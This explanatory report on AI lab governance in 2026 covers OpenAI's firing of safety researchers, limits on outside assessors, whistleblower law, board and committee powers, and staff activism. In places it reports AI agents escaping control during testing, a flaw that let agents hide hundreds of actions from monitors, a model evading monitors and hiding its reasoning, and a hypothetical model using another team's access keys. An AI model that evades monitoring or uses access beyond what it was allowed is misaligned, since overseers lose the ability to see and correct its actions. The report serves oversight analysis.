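On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* names these bodies as the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter asked OpenAI to admit outside assessors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. They agreed that keeping models' reasoning readable needs a commitment from the whole industry, but they stood by the dismissals.

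### Where the two accounts conflict

Both sides have also spoken to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI gave NPR a statement too, and NPR's report, which KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, quotes the researchers' posts on X.

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why it dismissed them | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons are a pretext; Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the real reason |
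| Whether safety concerns mattered | They played no part | Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning |
| Contact with outside researchers | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" |
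| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI gave this as its reason; she had asked it to remove the access almost a year earlier |
| Explanation | Individual employment matters should generally stay private | Nobody gave them a written account of what they had mishandled |

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have broken a rule by using Signal, and OpenAI may have punished him more harshly because he was a persistent critic. The Information's article gave the company an ordinary reason to investigate, and the people who had been talking to Greenblatt were obvious ones to question. But OpenAI had authorised at least some of that contact, so the contact alone is poor evidence of a leak.

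The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because if the text is gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use it to show whether anyone passed on a secret. The evidence about Wang is also confusing. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, told the executive's side at once and shared it with nobody. If OpenAI did not object to her access, it must have objected to something else she did, but it has not said what.

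OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations shows that the three researchers' position on readable reasoning was acceptable at the company. It is weaker evidence about why the company dismissed them, because managers can accept an argument and still resent the person who keeps making it.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rules involved. It has not said whether it found The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies giving the publication confidential information. What happened to the other employees investigators questioned is also unclear. If some of them had used Signal the same way and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be more credible.

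### Lawsuits and inquiries since October

As of December 2026, none of the three researchers appears to have sued. Common Dreams quoted Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, as promising to send OpenAI "a demand for transparency". No reply from the company appears to be public.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Its introduction does not mention the dismissals. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

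In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the state. If the Attorney General is right about the subpoenas, staff who saw the incidents could tell the state what to ask for. OpenAI's reporting policy allows them to do so.

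### Which conversations SB 53 protects

All three worked on safety or alignment teams, so they were probably covered employees under California's SB 53. The law protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR, a private non-profit. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, SB 53 would not protect him, even though OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR.

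Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also does not protect reports to private organisations outside the company. The proposed federal law, S. 1792, would add protection for reports to members of Congress, but not to assessors. EU law may offer a way round this, because it lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an assessor to do this, staff who reported a breach to it would be using a protected channel.

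The researchers' internal arguments are more likely to be protected. The senior executive and perhaps the board member whom Balesni approached could count as people with authority over him. But SB 53 would protect the researchers only if they had reasonable cause to fear a specific, catastrophic danger. A proposal that the industry avoid a type of design is probably too general. A warning that a particular model was already hiding its reasoning and evading its monitors would come closer to qualifying, though the employee would still have to connect that behavior to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

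To use section 1102.5, a researcher must have reported a suspected breach of law. Telling a manager that OpenAI's public claims about its monitoring were false might qualify, especially since the Attorney General now makes the same claim in court. None of the three has publicly said they made such a report.

If one of the researchers made a protected report and could show that it probably contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. It might be able to do so without recovering any deleted messages, by arguing that using an unapproved app for sensitive work was reason enough. A court could then ask whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for using Signal, which Korbak says is common throughout Silicon Valley.

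### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 after an internal investigation. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. According to The Free Press Journal, Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

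OpenAI could cite this case to show that it dismisses suspected leakers consistently. Its critics could answer that the people it suspects repeatedly include safety staff. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted Aschenbrenner and Izmailov among eight people known for their AI safety concerns who had recently left. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treats suspected leakers on other teams. Izmailov had already moved to work on reasoning, which slightly weakens the critics' reading. Internal politics may also have played a part, since Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped try to remove Sam Altman.

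Aschenbrenner's case most closely resembles Balesni's, because both men say that what they sent outside the company was harmless. Korbak's position was different, because OpenAI had put him on the team that worked with METR. An employee in that role has to share some internal information to do the job, so he needs to know exactly what he may share.

### What staff may tell assessors

Anthropic sets this limit by topic. In October 2026 it announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware, and internal tools and systems. According to Hindustan Times, it told employees they should share information with METR, except for categories such as "model architectures" (the internal designs of its models), which it said have a high risk of leaking. The instruction lets staff speak on most subjects but gives them no legal protection. An employee whom Anthropic punished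 for following it would still have a strong argument that she had done what the company asked.

OpenAI has controlled access more closely. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept the devices it lent them in the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

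On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six evaluators to spend four months at the company studying whether its models try to undermine human control. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, although they can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

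Suppose the evaluator who found nine bad runs out of 150 worked at OpenAI and was not on its list. Apollo could ask to meet her only if it already knew about her. If OpenAI agreed to the meeting, it would know she had spoken to Apollo, so she could hardly warn Apollo confidentially.

Assessors need this kind of help because they have too much material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR and Redwood, in their report on Hugging Face, said they had delegated much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. An employee who tells assessors which logs to open could save them days of work.

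Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a personal stake in the matter, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff since the dismissals. But even a modest effect could matter. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The assessor then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear halves each employee's chance of mentioning it, the assessor's chance of hearing about it drops to 65%. If only three employees know, it drops from 49% to 27%.

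### What assessors may publish

OpenAI has also limited what assessors can tell the public, though its terms have loosened in some respects during 2026.

| Assessment of OpenAI | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot, published in October | A broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI had redacted |
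| Apollo's pilot, announced in November | Its own conclusions, with an explanation of how any redactions affect them |
| Transluce's pilot, starting in December | Results on released models only, with an account of what access OpenAI refused |

METR (2026) disclosed the June approval rule at the top of its post. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the monitoring pilot, but the public received only the summary. Because METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions, readers could not tell whether a topic was missing because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing.

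Apollo and Transluce can now say publicly when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. A worried employee would therefore help most by pointing Apollo to evidence it can check itself, such as test logs.

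According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. Outsiders have no other way to examine such a model, so this restriction keeps some of the most useful findings from the public. Transluce will send its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with the committee directly. An employee's warning could reach the board this way even if her managers had dismissed it, provided OpenAI had approved her to speak with Transluce.

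Altman had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the access its employees have. Mother Jones and Mowshowitz conclude that the November terms fall short, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. METR is one of the four assessors, which counts against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissals to stop working with it. However, METR's access is narrower than it had proposed in October, and OpenAI chooses how much each assessor sees.

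### Secrecy about model designs

OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons to protect the designs of their models. A rival that learned of a better architecture could copy the idea without stealing any code. Assessors often work with several competing companies. Developers worry that these assessors could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times. If every employee could decide alone what to tell outsiders, one person's poor judgement could reveal a valuable secret.

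But a model's design can be the safety problem. If an Anthropic employee thought a new architecture would make a model's reasoning unreadable, the exclusion could stop her from explaining why to METR. METR could still examine the finished model's chain of thought, but by then Anthropic would have spent heavily on training the model and would be less willing to abandon it.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with assessors. The rules could let an employee say that a planned design makes reasoning harder to read, and roughly by how much, without explaining how the design works. They could also name an approved messaging channel and someone who can quickly decide whether a document is safe to send. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed the secrets from his proposal before sharing it. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it thinks he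 removed enough.

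## OpenAI's board in November 2023 and the safety powers boards hold now

Balesni took his proposal to a member of OpenAI's board, which had the power to decide who ran the company. The board had used that power on Friday 17 November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board.

### What the board could do in 2023

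OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not cover the cost, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit business that could take investment. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces how the charity kept control. The charity owned a small company that ran the for-profit partnership and managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested, so the charity's board controlled all of them.

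OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements that capped their profits and put the mission first. Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's subsidiary but had no seat on the board. According to *Non-profit motives*, a November 2023 article, a majority of directors could add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors who held no shares in it. Sutskever and the three independent directors formed the majority that dismissed Altman. Sutskever has testified that he had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year, and that it became feasible only after several departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

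### What the directors said then and later

The only reason the board gave for removing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). The board did not accuse him of releasing anything unsafe. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman lost his position as chairman.

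Toner wrote later that month that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and denied that the directors had wanted to slow its work. In a May 2024 podcast, she gave the examples that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. She and McCauley also wrote in *The Economist* that month that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

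Several of those involved testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its charitable origins. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati, who had supported Altman's return, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

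Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He has since said under oath that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and that it did not occur to him to check her accounts with the other people involved. He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors may still have been right about Altman, but they had not gathered evidence that would persuade people who trusted him.

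### How far safety was the reason

People disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. After his return, the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

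Other evidence connects the loss of trust to safety. Musk's lawyers alleged at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on charities whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed the allegation was true. Sutskever's memo covered the same episode, but he later admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

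An earlier conflict had also arisen over a paper Toner co-wrote, which described how ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to rush their own products, even by bypassing internal safety reviews. Aprill and colleagues think that if this conflict lay behind the dismissal, the directors were carrying out their duty to the charity. Sutskever's testimony complicates this reading, because he thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish the paper, and at one point he supported removing Toner from the board.

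These accounts can be reconciled. Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews, even if no dangerous model is awaiting release. Distrust could therefore have been the board's immediate reason, and safety one reason it mattered so much. But there is no good evidence that the board was trying to stop a particular deployment.

### How Microsoft and the staff reversed the decision

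Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and was its largest investor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of Altman's dismissal and could not get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards. By 18 November he had lawyers drawing up a new company to house OpenAI's departing staff, according to California Insider. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, along with Brockman, who had resigned in protest.

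The board also struggled to find a replacement who would support its decision. Murati used her two days in charge to press for Altman's return. Her successor, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On 20 November employees threatened in a public letter to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. About 95% of the staff eventually signed, including Sutskever, who was still a director. According to CTech, he testified that without his change of course "the company would be destroyed".

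Employees could sign the letter without thinking the directors were wrong. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety, according to a court report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Others had a large financial interest in keeping the company intact. Aprill and colleagues point out that the letter would have meant more if the signatories had not stood to profit from OpenAI's valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion.

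Late on 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that the jury at the trial saw messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible directors. Microsoft, an investor with no vote on the board, therefore had a say in who joined it.

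### Why a legal power to dismiss was not enough

The directors' legal powers did not change during those five days. They controlled OpenAI's companies, and nobody could force them to reappoint Altman. But they had only their votes, unlike Beza's lower magistrates, whose towns might fight for them. They could not make employees stay, investors keep funding the company, or Microsoft choose them over Altman.

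The threat to leave became more believable as more people made it. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer's shares are worth $2 million if most of her colleagues stay and $200,000 if most leave, and Microsoft offers her a package worth $1.1 million. She does better by leaving only if she thinks a mass exit is more likely than not. A public letter with hundreds of names makes a mass exit seem more likely to her. She risks very little by signing it, since she never has to move if the board gives in.

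The directors could have let the company collapse. Sutskever recalled under oath that when executives said this would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission, Toner disagreed. She might have been right if, for instance, closing a company were the only way to stop a dangerous project. But Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, so a collapse would mostly have moved the same people to a company the charity did not control.

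The board might have done better if it had first secured a successor and Microsoft's agreement, or explained itself to the staff. But each step would have made Altman more likely to find out and organise against the directors. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. A board that plans to remove a popular chief executive therefore needs to recruit allies without the chief executive finding out, which is hard.

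Delaying a single model is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. Staff keep their salaries and most of the value of their shares, and nobody has an obvious reason to move to a competitor. This is a good argument for giving a board body the power to stop a deployment, so that directors who fear one can block it without removing the chief executive.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

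OpenAI's board gave its Safety and Security Committee this power in September 2024. A year later, OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected. They made the committee's role a condition of letting the change proceed. The main terms are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

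Anthropic relies on a different kind of body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The charity's board | The existing trustees |
| What it can stop | The release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds | No deployment directly, but it can replace most of the company's directors |
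| What it is told | Its chair receives whatever the business's directors regularly receive, plus anything else on safety that goes to them | Notice of certain major corporate changes, and some decisions about risky models |
| Who can change its powers | The charity's board, after notifying California | Shareholders, by a large enough majority, even if the trustees object |

The charity still appoints and removes the directors of the business. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan calls this a "critical foundational requirement" in its review of the conditions (Not For Private Gain). But directors can disagree about what the mission requires. One who wants a quick launch can argue that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival launches first.

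The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the business's board but may not sit on it. In May 2026 the other seven members of the charity's board, including Altman, sat on both boards, according to Courthouse News. The conditions gave OpenAI until October to have one more director who served only the charity. The charity's stake in the business was worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), so a delay that its directors thought was right for safety could still cost the charity money.

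Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The directors' attempt to do so in November 2023 is arguably an exception, but its outcome supports his point.

If the evaluator worked at OpenAI, the committee's chair would not hear of her nine bad runs unless somebody told him or presented them to the directors. He would then be in a strong position to investigate, because the memorandum entitles the charity to reasonable access to OpenAI's models and employees, and the charity's board settles any disagreement about what access the charity needs. The committee could therefore ask the evaluator to explain the logs herself, which would address the main reason a majority of directors might misjudge them.

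The committee's power to stop the launch is less clear, because her company plans only internal use. The memorandum refers to halting the "release" of models without defining the word. It also promises the committee an effective right to approve OpenAI's actions on safety and security in both development and deployment. That right probably extends to internal use, but executives could dispute this.

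OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but does not need the state's consent. California can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that under Delaware law the Attorney General represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". An employee cannot enforce these conditions, but can report violations to either attorney general.

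### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. A special class of stock lets them elect board members, and the share of seats they could fill was to grow over several years to a majority. As described in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They must use their powers to make sure the company balances profit against its public purpose.

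The trust's power resembles the power OpenAI's board used in 2023, but is one step further from decisions about deployment. If the trustees thought the evaluator's model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace enough directors and wait for the new ones to act. They could hardly do this in a week. If the new directors then dismissed the chief executive, staff might follow him, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, would have to decide whether to back the directors or the chief executive.

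The trust is better suited to slower problems. Directors who know that the trustees can replace them have a reason to take safety seriously before any crisis. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, before going ahead with a model that had reached a new risk level, executives had to send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and the trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this requirement may have changed.

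A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can override the trust. Anthropic defended this in 2023 as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong, and it set the required majority to rise as the trust gained power. The trust is therefore most secure when its decisions do little harm to shareholders' interests. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. They are also the people most likely to side with a popular chief executive.

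### Who took the pause decisions of 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its Astra model because internal tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*). On 18 August Altman announced a wider pause in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. "We have paused some frontier RL training," he wrote in a post (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026)). The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)).

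OpenAI and Altman presented these as the company's decisions. No public account appears to describe a vote, an order or a recommendation by the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have taken part privately. It would be odd if nobody had consulted it, since it has a right of approval.

The decisions are good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes accept a costly delay, but much weaker evidence of what the committee would do if executives wanted to go ahead. Executives can end a pause they chose themselves, while an order from the committee should bind them until the committee is satisfied. The committee's independence will be easier to judge if it ever publicly blocks a release that Altman supports.

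OpenAI's August changes also gave some staff a limited role in stopping work. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers training and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools. If an alert had caught the evaluator's model using another team's access keys during a test, her team would have had to pause the test while they investigated. It is not clear that the rule would let them postpone next week's launch, and the published description does not mention protection for someone who pauses an expensive run by mistake.

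### The directors' duty of oversight

Delaware courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, under a doctrine named after the 1996 case *Caremark*. Directors can be personally liable if they set up no system for bringing major legal and safety risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Most of these claims fail because the person suing must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

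In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no procedure that required managers to inform it. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. The directors of an AI developer would find it hard to argue that the safety of its models was any less central.

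A Delaware court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that senior officers also have a duty of oversight. A head of safety who deliberately kept serious warnings from the board could therefore be liable.

Courts apply the duty most readily when a company may be breaking the law and are reluctant to punish directors for taking lawful business risks. SB 53 makes the duty more useful here because it legally binds large developers to their published frameworks, and its quarterly reports make it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them.

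If the evaluator writes to the directors and attaches the nine logs, they have a warning they can't safely ignore. They could read it, question her manager and reasonably let the launch go ahead, because their duty requires them to pay attention but leaves the decision to them. The duty also doesn't delay the launch. Shareholders usually enforce it by suing on the company's behalf after a loss, and they have little reason to sue if a risky deployment raises the share price. OpenAI's charity has no shareholders, so enforcement there depends mainly on the attorneys general.

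### The board committee in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety, so the accord may have more effect at the other companies. A new committee at one of them could give an evaluator there a named recipient for her concerns. It could also strengthen the duty of oversight, because directors who ignore warnings received through a committee are easier to sue than directors who received none.

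A committee's power to stop a launch depends on who can replace its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could remove directors who blocked a model he wanted to release. A company that set up a committee only because of the accord could abolish it without breaking the law, but OpenAI would have to notify California's Attorney General before it weakened its own committee.

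## Staff acting together through letters, unions and works councils

Employees can't outvote a board, but enough of them acting together can make a decision too damaging to keep, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when they threatened to leave. Google employees tried something similar in 2018 over one particular use of AI.

### Project Maven and the pledge Google later dropped

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 employees sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, which ended in 2019. It also pledged not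 to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The staff got most of what they asked for, but Maven continued without Google. The US has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. A company that refuses a project can have as little effect on the outcome as an engineer who refuses a task, if somebody else will do the work.

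The pledge was only a company policy, so Google could drop it without anyone's consent, and did so in February 2025. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but Google does not appear to have changed course.

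Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said staff had only ever had indirect leverage, by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. Companies also now risk losing more business if they refuse the Pentagon. When Anthropic rejected a similar deal, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

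Google has also dismissed people for protesting. In April 2024 staff held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), while the protest group No Tech for Apartheid counts about 50. Google said that everyone it fired had disrupted its offices, which some of them deny. The dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law, but HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* found no public outcome. A company has less excuse to dismiss people for a petition than for a sit-in, but it can ignore a petition more easily.

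### The union effort at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with their union and a second one, Unite. Only CWU members voted, so the result says little about the other staff. They had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries
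- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- a right for each employee to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

The last demand would let an engineer refuse lawful work, which neither California's Labor Code nor the EU's whistleblower rules allow her to do safely. Her refusal alone would not stop the project if a colleague did the work instead. If six engineers could do a task, and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all six would refuse less than 2% of the time. Refusals are much more likely to stop a project when staff coordinate them. DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop making major improvements to products such as Gemini.

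On 19 May Google rejected voluntary union recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, a public body that mediates workplace disputes, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported on 1 December that a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was coming soon, but gave no date.

If the two sides can't agree, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. British government guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the rules for applications received from 30 October 2026. At least 10% of the workers concerned must already belong to the union. In a ballot, the union needs a majority of those who vote. If 600 of DeepMind's 1,200 staff voted, 301 votes, about a quarter of the staff, would be enough. A union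 that loses must wait three years before applying again.

Unions can lose recognition votes. In November 2026, British staff at the video game company Rockstar Games voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognition, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

Even if the DeepMind unions win, the law obliges Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and none of the four demands clearly falls within those subjects. Steinhorn reports that management has made this argument to staff, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* also describes business strategy and corporate governance as outside the scope of bargaining. Google could still agree voluntarily to discuss a right to refuse, and would have more reason to if the alternative were a strike.

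British law protects strikes only when the dispute mainly concerns employment matters, such as contract terms or duties. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped BBC staff from blocking a broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have had a lawful dispute if it had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind staff are asking for a very similar term. A strike for a right to refuse might therefore be lawful, even though a strike against the Pentagon contract would not be. However, later judges have warned unions against using a contract term to disguise a political dispute.

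Some DeepMind employees have acted alone. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had helped organise the union, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. She published her employment contract, which banned her for life from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change such clauses. The union lost an organiser, but her resignation may have prompted this change, which would help people who stayed. Google is also fighting a claim from a former DeepMind researcher who says it unfairly dismissed them for protesting against its work for Israel, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*.

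### "Pacing the Frontier"

Most staff protests at Google concerned military customers. In July 2026, employees of several rival companies signed a joint statement about the speed of AI development. They feared that AI systems could soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

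By the time "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, 1,134 AI insiders had signed the statement, which asks Washington for a way to slow AI down (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

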